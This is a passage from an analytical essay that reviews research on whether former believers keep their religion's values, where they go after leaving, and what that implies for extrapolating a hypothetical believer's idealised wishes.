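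Gayman reports that former believers also cared more than never-religious people about self-direction, hedonism and achievement. The researchers suggest that people who leave a restrictive religion may enjoy a new freedom to think for themselves, seek pleasure and show their ambition, but say this needs testing. This combination is odd under Schwartz's theory, which places self-direction and hedonism roughly opposite conformity and tradition on a circle, so a group that cares unusually strongly about one side should care less about the other.

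Former believers may give higher ratings to everything. Or some may still hold to tradition while others now strongly value pleasure, which would make the group's average high on both. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the former believers who score high on tradition score low on hedonism.

The residue was strongest among people who had left evangelical churches, and weaker and less consistent among those who had left mainline Protestantism, Catholicism and other traditions. Schwadel points to earlier research which found that evangelicals participated more in their religion and were more exposed to its messages.

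Former evangelicals can remain further from never-religious people than other leavers do, even if they have changed more. Suppose evangelicals average 5 on tradition before leaving, mainline Protestants 3.5 and never-religious people 2, and that everyone who leaves moves halfway to the never-religious average. The former evangelicals end at 3.5 and the former mainline Protestants at 2.75. The former evangelicals are still twice as far from the never-religious average, but they have also changed twice as much, by 1.5 points against 0.75. We might therefore expect someone who leaves a strict church to give up many of its values and still keep many of them.

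### What the panel recorded

The panel probably has no record of what the former evangelicals valued as teenagers, which researchers would need to tell whether their values changed. The questions about values seem to have appeared only in the fourth and last wave. They came from a separate project, Duke University's *Measuring Morality*, which gave American adults a long list of moral questionnaires, including Schwartz's, and then placed selected items in the youth panel. The Conversation's description of the research as asking one group the same questions over 10 or 11 years seems to fit the questions about religion better than those about values. *Linking Religious Upbringing to Young Adult Moral Formation* (2023), another analysis of the panel, likewise uses religious upbringing in adolescence to predict values and moral foundations in young adulthood. It finds that upbringing predicts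 them better than demographic background or parents' politics.

The study by Schwadel and colleagues tracks changes in religious affiliation but not in values. It improves on a one-time survey because participants named their religion while they had it, instead of recalling it years later, and the researchers know roughly when each person left. But it can't show whether a former Baptist's middling score on tradition at twenty-six is lower than it was at fifteen.

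Results for the young people who joined a religion give some reason to suspect that scores like this one reflect values held long before any religious change. The joiners cared more about security than people who had been religious throughout. If religions simply taught their members to value security, newcomers should have valued it less than lifelong members. Schwadel says the data can't show whether the joiners came to value security in their new religion or sought one out because they already did.

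People may also leave religion because of values they already hold. Schnabel (2025), in *America isn't becoming less spiritual. It's becoming differently spiritual*, argues that most Americans who feel tension between their own values and the demands of religious institutions have already left. If he is right, many former believers disagreed with their church's values before they left.

### Whether the residue fades

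In a four-wave panel of 2,071 adolescents and young adults, researchers also found a residue in the five moral foundations. *Religious Identity and Morality* suggests that this residue may fade over time. An article in The Conversation states more firmly that the longer ago people left religion, the more their morals and values resemble those of people who were never religious.

This is of limited use to a forecaster who doesn't know how fast the gap between Ruth and never-religious people closes. If the gap halved every five years, only about a thousandth of it would remain after the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky imagines, and her religious past would hardly affect a long extrapolation. If it halved every twenty-five years, a quarter would remain, which could still change a close decision, such as who gets the house.

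The evidence for fading is also less direct than it sounds. If the panel asked about moral foundations only in its last round, as seems likely, the researchers could not have measured whether the residue shrank in any one person. They would have had to compare people who left early in the study with people who left late. Suppose the early leavers average 2.5 on respect for authority and the late leavers 3.2. The early leavers may once have scored 3.2 as well and drifted down. But the gap could be just as large without any fading, because someone who leaves a church at fifteen has had fewer years of it than someone who leaves at twenty-four, and may never have taken to it.

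Religious values could still plausibly fade after people leave religion, partly because of what seems to sustain them. Schwadel and Hardy (2022), in *What Aspects of Religiosity are Associated with Values?*, examined seven aspects of religion in young Americans, including prayer, attendance and belief in God. How close people felt to God and how many religious friends they had accounted for much of the link between religion and values with a social focus. People who attended services more often cared less about values with a personal focus, such as pleasure and achievement.

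People who stop believing presumably stop feeling close to God fairly soon, but they can keep religious friends for years or for life. As with the taste for religious goods, the residue may therefore last longer in people who keep such friends, though here too their values may be the cause of the friendships rather than the result.

### Political views

Political views don't follow the residue pattern. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* draws on eight samples with 11,017 people in three countries. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, describes three outcomes the researchers thought possible. Former believers might stay relatively conservative (residue), move to the position of people who were never religious (departure), or become even more liberal than that in reaction against their religious past (reactance).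 Reactance is psychologists' term for pushing back against pressure.

Six of the samples were one-time surveys, with 7,089 adults in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. In five of the six, former believers were more liberal than believers and tended to hold much the same views as never-religious people. When the researchers pooled all six, former believers were more liberal than both other groups.

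The other two samples were panels. One was the National Study of Youth and Religion again, apparently with the same 2,071 participants as the work on moral foundations, so the two sets of results are not independent. Former believers in this panel were more liberal than believers and did not differ significantly from never-religious people. How long ago they had left made no difference.

These results count against a simple drift towards the never-religious average. If leaving a religion only removed its influence little by little, former believers' politics would start near the believers' average and move towards the never-religious average without passing it. People who had left last year would also be more conservative than people who had left ten years ago. But former believers in the pooled surveys had gone past the never-religious average, and recent leavers in the youth panel had already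 reached that average.

The panel result is the stronger of these objections. The researchers call their evidence for reactance modest because it appears only in the pooled surveys and may reflect the participants' ages or another peculiarity of the samples. Pooling can also create a difference that exists in none of the countries. Suppose everyone without a religion scores 5 for liberalism in one country and 3 in another, whether or not they were ever religious. If 80 of 100 former believers live in the more liberal country but only 40 of 100 never-religious people do, the former believers will average 4.6 and the never-religious people 3.8. Researchers have to account for such differences between countries before they can treat the gap as evidence of reactance.

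Another American study, *Former Christians express more progressive political views than lifelong nonbelievers* (Petrova, 2026), does find former Christians to the left of people raised without a religion. It reports that the difference seems closely linked to how threatening the former Christians find conservative Christian groups. If so, the difference may depend on their surroundings. Ruth might move further left in a town where her old church controls the school board than in a city where nobody mentions it, and she might move back if she stopped feeling threatened. A helper would then have to decide whether to count views she holds partly in self-defence among the wishes of an idealised Ruth, who would presumably face no such threat.

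The remaining panel, Family Foundations of Youth Development, is the most useful for a before-and-after comparison. It followed 1,857 adolescents and young adults and asked about both religion and politics more than once. Former believers again held views like those of never-religious people, and leaving a religion predicted a later move to the left. Political views did not significantly predict who would leave later. These results are much better evidence of change after leaving than a comparison of groups at a single age. However, something else, such as going away to university, could lead a person first to leave the church and then to move left. The panel also measured political views with a single broad question, which could miss someone who changed their mind about gay marriage but not about taxes.

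If the moral residue in the youth panel is real, some participants had adopted the politics of never-religious people while keeping part of their old religion's morality, so their values were changing at different speeds. Extrapolating Ruth's wishes to one year after her loss of faith might then give liberal politics combined with a strong respect for authority, but after twenty years only the liberal politics might remain.

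### Distress and the time of measurement

Former believers' answers to a researcher may also depend on how frightened they are at the time. For *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, Grupa and Zarzycka (2025) interviewed five former Catholics aged 15 to 18 who had stopped identifying with the religion 10 to 35 months earlier. All five described intense distress at the start. One was terrified that leaving the church meant going to hell, and another worried constantly about what people in the parish would think. Four said that such feelings had eased with time. One boy noticed that nothing terrible had happened to him and began to wonder how much God influences people's lives.

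Grupa and Zarzycka gave questionnaires to 602 secondary-school pupils in central Poland three times, at six-month intervals. Most were Catholic, and 268 completed every round. Pupils who reported more doubt, moral criticism and withdrawal from the church were also more anxious. The correlation was 0.31 in the first round, 0.27 in the second and 0.19 in the third. The link was stronger where religion was central to a pupil's life and absent where it was not. The model predicted an anxiety score of 2.51 for pupils with high religious centrality and 2.33 for those with low, on a scale from 1 to 4.

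Grupa and Zarzycka take the falling correlations as evidence that the distress fades. In their main statistical model, however, the weakening is just short of significance (p = 0.060, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and average anxiety in the whole group stayed flat at about 2.4. It is also strange that pupils' anxiety scores in the first round had a correlation of only 0.13 with their scores six months later and practically none with their scores after a year, because the questionnaire measures a general tendency to worry, which should be fairly stable. Scores for how central religion was to them show the same pattern. This pattern would appear if one pupil's answers in the first round had been mistakenly matched with another's in later rounds. Such a mistake would not affect the correlations within each round, but the study could then not show how any one pupil changed. The evidence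 that distress fades therefore rests largely on interviews with only five teenagers.

Still, the months after a loss of faith are probably a poor time to measure someone's values. Suppose Ruth fills in a questionnaire half a year after she stops believing, while she still lies awake thinking about hell and hasn't told her husband. She may rate security very highly because she feels she has none. A researcher would count this rating as residue from her religion, although it is a reaction to losing her religion and might be gone two years later. Her religion was at the centre of her life, so if the Polish results hold for adults, her early answers would be among the most misleading.

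A panel with long gaps between rounds groups together people at all these stages. In the youth panel, someone who left religion a month before the last round and someone who left four years before it could both count as having left in the same interval. If distress raises some scores and lowers others for a year or so, people who had just left may account for part of what looks like a lasting difference between former believers and everyone else.

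### How much adults change at all

Some of the change a panel records is only inconsistency, as when people misread a question or answer differently after a bad week, then return to their earlier answer. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) measured how much change remains after removing this inconsistency. They used 183 items from the General Social Survey, which questioned the same American adults three times over four years at various points between 2006 and 2014. The items cover attitudes and habits, such as views on abortion and church attendance, not Schwartz values.

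Their method depends on how well each of a person's first two answers predicts the third. If people have settled opinions and merely wobble around them, both earlier answers are equally informative, and the best forecast is their average. If people really change their minds, the second answer already includes the change and the first is out of date. Kiley and Vaisey's model allows for both:

expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

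Here α is a constant, β measures how consistently people answer, and φ measures how much the second answer counts relative to the first. A φ of 0.5 means no sign of lasting change, and a φ of 1 means that changes last. If someone answers 2 and then 4, with α at 0 and β at 1, the forecast is 3 when φ is 0.5 and 4 when φ is 1.

For most items φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 showed no evidence of lasting change. The question of whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion showed more change than most. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two rounds. If all of them had been fluctuating around an unchanged opinion, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third round, but 147 did. So there is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. The rate of lasting change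 over two years was below 1% for most items and no higher than 5% for any.

Young adults were more likely to change their views on some questions. On general political views, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30. The panels in which former believers moved to the left followed adolescents and young adults, who are at an age when political views can still change. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen to Ruth if she lost her faith at fifty over a bishop's conduct.

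Lasting change was comparatively common in only two groups of items, religious activity and views on public spending. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that changes in public behaviour are more likely to last than changes in private opinion because other people help maintain them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and presumably the reverse happens when someone stops. Views on whether children should obey or think for themselves, which are close to the values of conformity and self-direction, also showed some lasting change.

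These low rates make it less remarkable that people keep their values after losing their faith. If most adults keep most of their opinions for years whatever happens to them, a former believer who still respects authority may be no different from anyone else. But the rates don't show that losing a faith has little effect, because very few people lose one in any two years. Suppose 2 adults in 100 do, and half of them permanently change their minds about abortion. Even if nobody else changed, the rate for the whole population would be 1%, about what Kiley and Vaisey found.

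The abortion example also shows why one survey before leaving and one after are not enough. A researcher with only the first two rounds would have counted all 257 people as having changed their minds. To distinguish a new value from a temporary answer, a panel needs at least one more round after the person leaves, preferably once the early distress is over.

### Persistence, fading or reversal

None of the panels is known to have measured Schwartz values or moral foundations in the same people before and after they left religion, so most of the verdicts below are based on comparisons between groups. "Reversal" means that former believers differ from religious people even more than never-religious people do.

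| Value | Former believers in the panels | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition, conformity, security | Below believers, above never-religious people | Partial persistence, perhaps fading |
| Benevolence | Below believers, not clearly above never-religious people | Little sign of persistence |
| Universalism | Believers do not stand out to begin with | Little for leaving to change |
| Self-direction, hedonism, achievement | Above never-religious people | Possible reversal |
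| Moral foundations | Between the two groups | Partial persistence, perhaps fading |
| Political views | Level with never-religious people | Change without residue, with weak signs of reversal in one-time surveys |

Tradition scores call for some caution because one tradition item in Schwartz's full questionnaire is about religious belief. If the youth panel included that item, the scores may understate how much respect for custom former believers kept. Conformity and security don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of persistence.

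The finding on benevolence is surprising because volunteers in the New Zealand survey who lost their religion mostly kept volunteering. Both results can be true if people keep helping out of habit after helping becomes less important to them. Schafer and Upenieks (2025), in *Shifts in American Religiosity and Spirituality from 1995 to 2014*, provide some evidence from older adults. Their panel began with 7,108 Americans aged 25 to 74 and still had 3,294 of them almost twenty years later. People who called themselves both religious and spiritual throughout had a stronger sense of contributing to others than those who were neither, and those who were spiritual but not religious fell in between.

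Schafer and Upenieks trace this to two sources, congregational activity and a personal sense of something beyond oneself. If Ruth left her church, she would lose the congregation but might keep that personal sense if she went on praying or took up meditation. However, a sense of contributing is not quite a value. If hers fell, she might care about her neighbours as much as ever but have fewer chances to help them.

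Self-direction, hedonism and achievement count as reversals only if believers care least about them, because former believers have then moved past people who were never religious. If believers care most about them, former believers have kept part of what they had. Schwadel and Hardy's finding that frequent churchgoers care less about values of this kind supports reversal, and the researchers' guess about newfound freedom also fits it. But ambitious, independent-minded teenagers are also likely to leave a church, so former believers may have held these values before they left.

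## Evidence on whether values change before belief is lost or after

Former believers' values are a less reliable guide to what a current believer would want if they held those values before they left. Asking what Ruth would want if she knew more assumes that her belief would change first and her values would then adjust. If most people left a religion because they already wanted things it forbids, the values researchers find in them afterwards would be part of the reason they left, and a poor guide to what a contented believer would want if she knew more.

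Even before they leave a belief system, people who leave differ from those who stay, which researchers call selection. When a supposed effect of leaving is actually one of its causes, they call it reverse causation.

### Chinese Protestants before and after leaving

Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, reduced the selection problem by first measuring values before anyone had left the faith. They gave 632 Chinese Protestants the same questionnaires six times over three years, during which 188 stopped calling themselves Protestants. Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, reports that just over 82% of the leavers became non-believers, a few became Catholics, Buddhists or Taoists, and the rest chose "other".

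In the first survey, the future leavers already cared less than the others about conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more about self-direction, hedonism and power. Hui and colleagues concluded that the leavers' beliefs and values looked more like those of non-believers in other studies than those of believers. The tradition item about religious belief might explain their low tradition scores, but not the differences in conformity or hedonism.

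After they left, their values changed in much the same way as those of people who stayed, except that stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement, rose more among the leavers. That difference could be due to chance, since ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. It could also reflect a tendency that existed before they left, because Hui, Lau and colleagues found in *Psychological predictors of Chinese Christians’ church attendance and religious steadfastness* (2015) that Christians who valued stimulation and power were more likely to leave.

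The study may have missed a real difference, but a simple comparison of 188 leavers with the other 444 participants would usually detect a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. So leaving probably didn't shift the average leaver's values very far within the three years. Individual leavers may still have changed a lot in opposite directions, much as mental health improved in about half of them and got worse in the other half.

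People who join a religion seem to follow a different order. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui's team, compared new converts with 92 people who had been Christians throughout and 92 who had remained non-believers. Several of the converts' personal values changed over three years, but their personalities did not. One plausible reason is that converts gain a congregation and people whose job is to teach them new values, whereas nobody teaches people who stop going to church what to want instead. Ruth might therefore change more if she left her church for a weekly humanist group than if she stayed at home on Sundays.

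Christians are a minority in Chinese societies, and most of these participants were students. A student in Hong Kong who leaves Christianity may go back to sharing the outlook of most classmates, whereas Ruth would be giving up the outlook of nearly everyone she knows.

### Germans and Americans over a longer period

Chen and Streib looked much further back. They followed 502 of their German and American participants, with measurements on average eight years before and eight years after participants reported leaving the religion they grew up in. People were more likely to leave if they had scored high on openness to experience and low on extraversion and positive relations with others. Afterwards, leavers were still less extraverted and also had a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed effortful thought.

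Low extraversion is on both lists, so leaving a religion can't be the only reason that former believers are less outgoing. Religiosity predicted leaving more strongly. Future leavers already rated themselves as less religious and trusted their religion's texts and teachings less, so many of them had not been devout eight years earlier. They scored lower on every dimension of religiosity before, during and after leaving.

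*Predicting deconversion* (Streib and Chen, 2024), an earlier analysis from the same project, gives some idea of how much this matters. Participants rated their religiosity on a five-point scale in 2010 or 2011. Each extra point multiplied their odds of reporting a deconversion about five years later by 0.65. If the effect is the same at each step, someone who chose 1 had more than five times the odds of someone who chose 5.

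That analysis found no effect of openness, which is a reason for some caution about the newer result. The dates of leaving are also known only roughly, because the questionnaire asked whether people had left a religious tradition or worldview "in the recent or more distant past". Streib and Chen allowed for people who had already said yes in an earlier round, but someone who drifted away in the 1990s might not describe it as leaving until many years later.

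The result on need for cognition complicates a popular account that thinking hard leads people out of religion. *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures* reports signs, in several large studies, that more reflective people are more likely to have left a religion. If the reflection came first, these people are fairly close to the idealised Ruth, who examines her beliefs and finds them wanting. But a survey taken afterwards would show the same association if people develop a taste for hard thinking after they leave, as Chen and Streib's outcomes suggest. The Bielefeld project could not test this order well. It had no questions on need for cognition in 2010 and 2011, and scores from the second round did not significantly predict who reported leaving by the third, though the estimate was very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.20 to 1.54).

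Values affect extrapolation whether they change before or after belief is lost. If losing her faith made Ruth enjoy argument more, she would reflect differently afterward than she did when she was reasoning her way out, and a helper would have to decide which way of reflecting to use.

In the version they submitted to the journal, Chen and Streib also made the bolder claim that signs of a religious residue "appear to be overturned by secularization trajectories toward religious irrelevance", meaning that leavers keep drifting until religion hardly matters to them. They dropped this sentence from the abstract of the published article, which instead reports evidence for an "active deconvert", someone who takes an active part in the change. The dropped claim is therefore weak support for the idea that residue disappears. It also concerns religiosity, and a person can lose all interest in religion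 and still respect authority. And if many leavers were never very religious, they may have had little residue to lose.

### Personality before and after

Personality traits aren't values, but they offer a rough check on whether leaving a religion changes people more generally. In *Religion and the Development of Character*, Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2020) tracked 886 people who left religion and 540 who joined one, using the same New Zealand survey that supplied the evidence on volunteering. Before they left, the leavers became less agreeable and scored higher on honesty-humility (sincerity, modesty and lack of greed). Their personalities did not change afterwards.

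The joiners changed in the opposite order. According to a summary on the religion website Patheos, they showed no change before conversion and then rose in honesty-humility, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Hui's team found the same contrast for values in another country, using different questionnaires, so it deserves some weight.

*Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used 11 waves of data on about 20,000 Dutch adults, including 450 who left Christianity. Those who left became slightly less agreeable, conscientious and open when they left. Their average well-being did not change, though the average could hide a split like the one among the Chinese leavers.

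| People studied | Personality before leaving | Personality at the time of leaving or later |
|---|---|---|
| Germans and Americans | High openness, low extraversion | Low extraversion |
| Chinese Protestants | Low emotional stability | Changed no differently from those who stayed |
| New Zealanders | Falling agreeableness, rising honesty-humility | No change after leaving |
| Dutch adults | No clear warning signs | Small falls in agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness |

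The studies disagree about what kind of person leaves. In one, people who left were high in openness beforehand. In another, their openness fell at the time they left, and in the Chinese study openness didn't predict leaving. The studies agree more that leaving changes personality little afterwards. This is only slight evidence against the view that a new agent replaces the believer, because a person can stay as sociable and tidy as before while giving up what they once lived for.

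### Leaving because of values

Values can change before belief is lost when people come to disagree morally with their church. *Millennials are abandoning organized religion. A new study provides insight into why* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of such disagreement by Landon Schnabel and three colleagues. They used the National Study of Youth and Religion, the American panel that supplied much of the evidence on residue. They followed more than 1,300 young people through four survey waves between 2003 and 2013 and drew on 183 in-depth interviews, analysing in detail the interviews with 54 people whose religious involvement had fallen sharply.

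Religious attendance and affiliation fell most steeply among those who supported same-sex marriage and abortion rights. This supports the values-first order only if they held these views before they began to withdraw, since people may also adopt them after they stop listening to sermons. Political views in general may even change after people leave religion. Petrova reports that in another youth panel, people moved to the left after leaving, and their political views did not predict whether they would leave.

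The interviews provide better evidence of order. As a teenager, Daniela was active in her church and in her school's Gay-Straight Alliance, so she held her inclusive values while she still belonged to the church. She later rejected organised religion but kept a belief in something beyond herself. Chris, a devout Catholic at first, became frustrated with his church's opposition to same-sex marriage and eventually stopped going to Mass. People sometimes describe their reasons for leaving as more principled than they were, but the researchers interviewed participants as events unfolded, which leaves less room for this than a single interview years later.

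Schnabel adds that many of these young people were fed up with organisations whose traditions had taught them to love others and be people of integrity. If so, the values that led them to leave came partly from the religion. Ruth might leave in the same way, because her church taught her to protect the weak but shielded an abusive priest. A helper could probably predict much of what she would want afterwards by asking her, while she still believes, which of the church's teachings she would keep if she had to choose.

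Many of those who left apparently gave up the institution but kept believing in God. In the panel as a whole, religious affiliation fell about 29 points, from nearly 89% to 60%, while belief in God fell only about 17 points, from 83% to 66%. People who left but still believe in God are poor examples of what happens when someone learns that a religion is false.

Moral objections can also start a process that ends in disbelief. Petrova (2026) reports in *Hypocrisy and intolerance drive religious doubt among college students* that American college students often begin to question their faith because religious groups behave intolerantly or hypocritically. A bishop's hypocrisy is some evidence against a church's claim that God guides it, but strictly speaking it isn't evidence against the existence of God. An idealised Ruth who reasoned perfectly might therefore keep a belief that the real Ruth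 would lose. In that case, extrapolating from people who left over a bishop's conduct would give the wrong answer for the idealised Ruth.

### Private doubt before public departure

Nearly all of these studies date the loss of faith by what people call themselves, and people can stop believing long before they change the label. So although values seem to change before people leave, they may not change before belief is lost. The 450 Dutch leavers declined in religious belief and practice before, during and after leaving. *The Tides of Religion* (Cranney, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of about 489 American adolescents whose attendance at services fell from a little under once a month at age 12 to a few times a year at 19. It concludes that many young people who seem to drop their faith on leaving home began to do so much earlier.

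Suppose Ruth privately stops believing in 2020, cares less about conformity by 2022 and leaves her church in 2024. A researcher who surveys her in 2023 and 2026 will find that her low conformity score came before her departure, and may count it as a cause when it was really an effect of losing her belief. The two surveys would give the same results if she had instead stopped caring about conformity in 2015 and begun to doubt because of it.

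Hui's results can be read in at least two ways. Either the future leavers never had the values of typical Protestants, or some once had them and lost them as their faith weakened. Hui and colleagues lean towards the second reading when they write that changes in beliefs and values may have begun "long before the actual faith exit". The study has almost no bearing on contented believers if the first reading is right, but if the second is right, it could have been quite informative about them had the surveys begun ten years earlier.

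Researchers could find out whether values or beliefs change first by asking the same people about specific beliefs and values every year, starting while they are still committed. *Causal Relationship between Religiosity and Value Priorities* takes a step in this direction and finds influence both ways. About two years later, people with a more mature "horizontal" faith, which is concerned with other people, valued self-direction more and security less. But people who valued benevolence more also grew in both this kind of faith and the "vertical" kind, which is concerned with God. The result on self-direction suggests that faith doesn't always push people towards obedience, so some of Ruth's independence might come from her religion.

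Values and beliefs can also change each other gradually. A slight dislike of the pastor's views on women could make Ruth more willing to read a critical book, which could make her less deferential, and so on. After enough of these steps, which came first is not a very interesting question. It would still matter what happened if someone started the process by proving to a perfectly happy Ruth that her religion was false.

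### Believers who would never have left

A contented believer lies outside the range of most of this evidence. Suppose people rate how much they value conformity on a scale from 1 to 6, and future leavers average 3.2 before they go and 3.0 afterwards. Ruth starts at 5. Losing a faith might bring everyone to about the same level, or it might take the same small amount off everyone's score:

| Person | Score before | If everyone ends at 3.0 | If everyone drops by 0.2 |
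|---|---|---|---|
| Typical leaver | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ruth | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Both rules fit the typical leaver equally well, but their predictions for Ruth differ by 1.8 points. Hui's finding that leavers' values hardly changed is therefore no reason to expect the same of Ruth, since those leavers may have had little left to change.

Researchers could choose between the rules by comparing the few leavers who started with scores like Ruth's with people who had the same high scores and stayed. They would need that comparison because anyone who scores unusually high in one survey tends to score lower in the next. The sample would be small. If one in ten of Hui's 188 leavers had started out as committed as Ruth, there would be 19 of them. Older leavers are also scarce, because most Americans who leave their childhood religion have done so by 30. And if Schnabel is right that most Americans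 who felt a tension between their values and their church have already left, the remaining believers are mostly the people we can learn least about by studying past leavers.

Another approach is to study people who left religion because of something other than their own values. Cranney and colleagues review studies that compare regions whose laws require different amounts of schooling, which generally find that more education makes people less religious. Some of the people affected would presumably have kept their faith under a different law, which makes them more like Ruth than like people who left over a moral disagreement. But extra schooling can change people's values without changing their religion, so differences in the law alone can't isolate the effect of losing faith. Family income has the same drawback. PsyPost's *Financial security in childhood predicts a later loss of religious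 faith* describes an analysis of about 2,800 Christian teenagers in which household income helped predict who would stop believing, but a comfortable childhood probably also affects how much people care about security or pleasure. The collapse of a whole political system avoids part of this problem, because few of its believers chose it.

A helper shouldn't assume that everyone who stays is contented, either. At the American Academy of Religion (2025), Oakley Hill presented a theory based on the experiences of former Latter-day Saints. Under this theory, a clash of values worsens a member's conflicts with a church until leaving seems less bad than staying unhappily, so two people with the same objections may behave differently because one has more to lose. Ruth works at a church school and most of her friends belong to the church, so she could disagree with a lot before leaving became worthwhile.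 If she privately thinks her church treats gay pupils cruelly but stays for her salary, the young Americans who left over such things are a reasonable guide to part of what she would want.

If Ruth stays because she agrees with the church and loves it, the leavers are a much poorer guide. She might still experience some of the same effects if she left, such as seeing fewer people on Sundays and having fewer chances to volunteer, because these follow from the departure itself. She probably would not share the leavers' taste for independence, since that may be what made them leave. A forecast for her in this case should allow for a wider range of outcomes than the leavers' histories suggest, from almost no change in her values to far more change than theirs.

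## Where people go after leaving: survey counts and life histories

Some people who leave a church become atheists, and others join a stricter church than the one they left. What Ruth wanted later would probably depend a good deal on which path she took. In a strict new church, she might again give away a tenth of her income, though to different people. If she left religion altogether, she would need another reason to donate anything. Researchers have counted how many people take each path and have interviewed some of them several times over fifteen years.

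### Six routes out of a religion

Heinz Streib of Bielefeld University and his colleagues distinguish six routes:

1. A secular exit ends belief, practice and membership. A Catholic stops believing in God, stops praying and leaves the church.
2. A privatising exit ends membership but not belief. A couple give up going to church and read the Bible together at home.
3. A heretical exit leads to new beliefs or practices without a new organisation. A former Baptist takes up meditation and comes to believe in reincarnation.
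4. Religious switching leads to a similar organisation, as when a Methodist becomes a Presbyterian.
5. An integrating exit leads to an organisation that is more at ease with the society around it. Enstedt, Larsson and Mantsinen (2020), in *Handbook of Leaving Religion*, mention Hasidic Jews who become liberal Jews.
6. An oppositional exit leads to an organisation in greater tension with society, as when a lukewarm Lutheran joins a fundamentalist group.

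*Deconverted Hearts in a Deconverted Church* (Kovac, 2024) describes evangelicals who have grown uncomfortable with their conservative subculture. Some leave organised religion entirely, while others join more progressive evangelical churches.

A forecaster who knows only that Ruth will leave her church therefore can't predict whether she will become more or less strict. The surveys of religious residue don't help much, because they count someone who moves from a mild church to a severe one as a current believer, even if the move changed their values more than losing their faith would have.

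### Counts from the United States and Germany

Streib used the 2008 round of the International Social Survey Programme to estimate how many people take some of these routes. The survey asked 1,348 Americans and 1,669 Germans about their religion in childhood and now, their belief in God, and whether they thought of themselves as religious or spiritual. From their answers, he divided people who had grown up in a religion but no longer belonged to one into three groups. The shares in the table are calculated from his counts.

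| Where they went | US, whole sample | US, share of these leavers | Germany, whole sample | Germany, share of these leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular life | 3.7% | 32% | 9.4% | 66% |
| Private belief | 2.4% | 21% | 2.4% | 17% |
| Unaffiliated spirituality | 5.4% | 47% | 2.4% | 17% |

About a third of the American leavers had become secular, compared with two thirds of the German ones. The percentages correspond to roughly 155 American leavers and 237 German ones, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

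The best single prediction for a German leaver is that they become secular, which would be right two times in three. For an American, it is unaffiliated spirituality, which would be right slightly less than half the time.

The shares depend on who counts as a leaver. Another 12.4% of the Americans and 5.0% of the Germans had switched from their childhood religion to another. If we include them, about 16% of American leavers and about half of German leavers became secular. The survey did not show how strict the new organisations were, so Streib could not divide the switchers among the last three routes.

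The shares also depend on how "secular" is defined. Among Americans who had left religion without joining another, 41% said they neither followed a religion nor considered themselves spiritual. This is higher than the 32% in the table, presumably because some of the 41% still believed in God.

### Whether surroundings explain the difference

Streib suggests two reasons why so many more German leavers become secular. One is that the sample includes East Germany, which is among the most secular regions in the world. The other is that Germany has few religious organisations for people who call themselves spiritual rather than religious. Americans who leave a church can probably find such a group, so they are less likely than Germans to end up without a religious community.

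He finds some support for this in questionnaires from 53 German and 66 American leavers, whom his team compared with current members of the groups they had left. The German leavers scored lower than members on self-acceptance, good relations with others and purpose in life, where the gap was about two thirds of a standard deviation. American leavers scored no lower than members on any of these, and higher on autonomy and personal growth.

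We would expect this if Americans found new company more easily. But the German leavers may have been unhappier before they left, since people who had poor relations with others were more likely to leave in the team's questionnaire panel.

The difference in destinations could also come from differences in who leaves. In the 2008 survey, 28% of Germans said they had never believed in God, compared with 4% of Americans, so many German leavers may have had little faith to lose. Suppose that in both countries 20% of leavers who were once devout become secular, while 80% of those who were never very religious do. If 80% of American leavers were once devout, but only 23% of German leavers were, then 32% of American leavers and 66% of German leavers would become secular. These match the shares in the table, even though the example assumes that devout leavers are equally likely to become secular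 in both countries.

Surroundings would still matter in that case, because they would have shaped how devout people were before leaving. But this wouldn't help much in predicting what happens to Ruth, who is already devout. Her surroundings could strongly influence where she would go or have almost no influence, and the counts are compatible with both. To find out, researchers would have to compare Germans and Americans who were equally devout before they left.

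Even people from the same family, not just the same country, can leave in different ways. Niskanen interviewed siblings who had left Conservative Laestadianism, a strict Lutheran revival movement, and found that their experiences of leaving differed. Leaving was often gradual, and inherited beliefs persisted alongside newer ones.

### Leaving more than once

A count of where people are now also misses people who have moved more than once. The best figures on this, which Streib summarises, are fairly old. They come from a Pew Research Center study, published in 2009, that re-interviewed 2,867 Americans. It found that 44% no longer belonged to their childhood religion or Protestant denomination, and another 9% had left it at some point and come back. So about one in six of those who had ever left had returned.

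More than half of those who had changed religious affiliation had done so more than once, and among Protestants the figure was 70%. Many Americans have left religion altogether since 2009, so these proportions may differ today.

A survey that compares only childhood and present religion would count returners as people who never left. A survey taken while they were away would count them as leavers, and a researcher might record their values at that point as the outcome. If Ruth left at forty and returned at forty-eight, an extrapolation that stopped after five years would give her wishes at forty-five, three years before she returned.

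Religious labels change often over shorter periods too. In a study described by the John Templeton Foundation, the psychologists Neal Krause and Gail Ironson asked people twice, seven years apart, whether they were religious, spiritual, both or neither. A quarter gave a different answer the second time, though older people were less likely to abandon a label. Some of these changes were probably just inconsistent answers.

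### The Bielefeld interviews

Survey counts don't explain how people took a particular route. Between 2002 and 2005, Streib's team collected questionnaires from almost 1,200 people in Germany and the United States. Of these, 129 had left a religious group, and the rest still belonged to the groups the 129 had left. The team interviewed 272 of the participants, according to Bielefeld University's *New Book*, an announcement of the follow-up volume.

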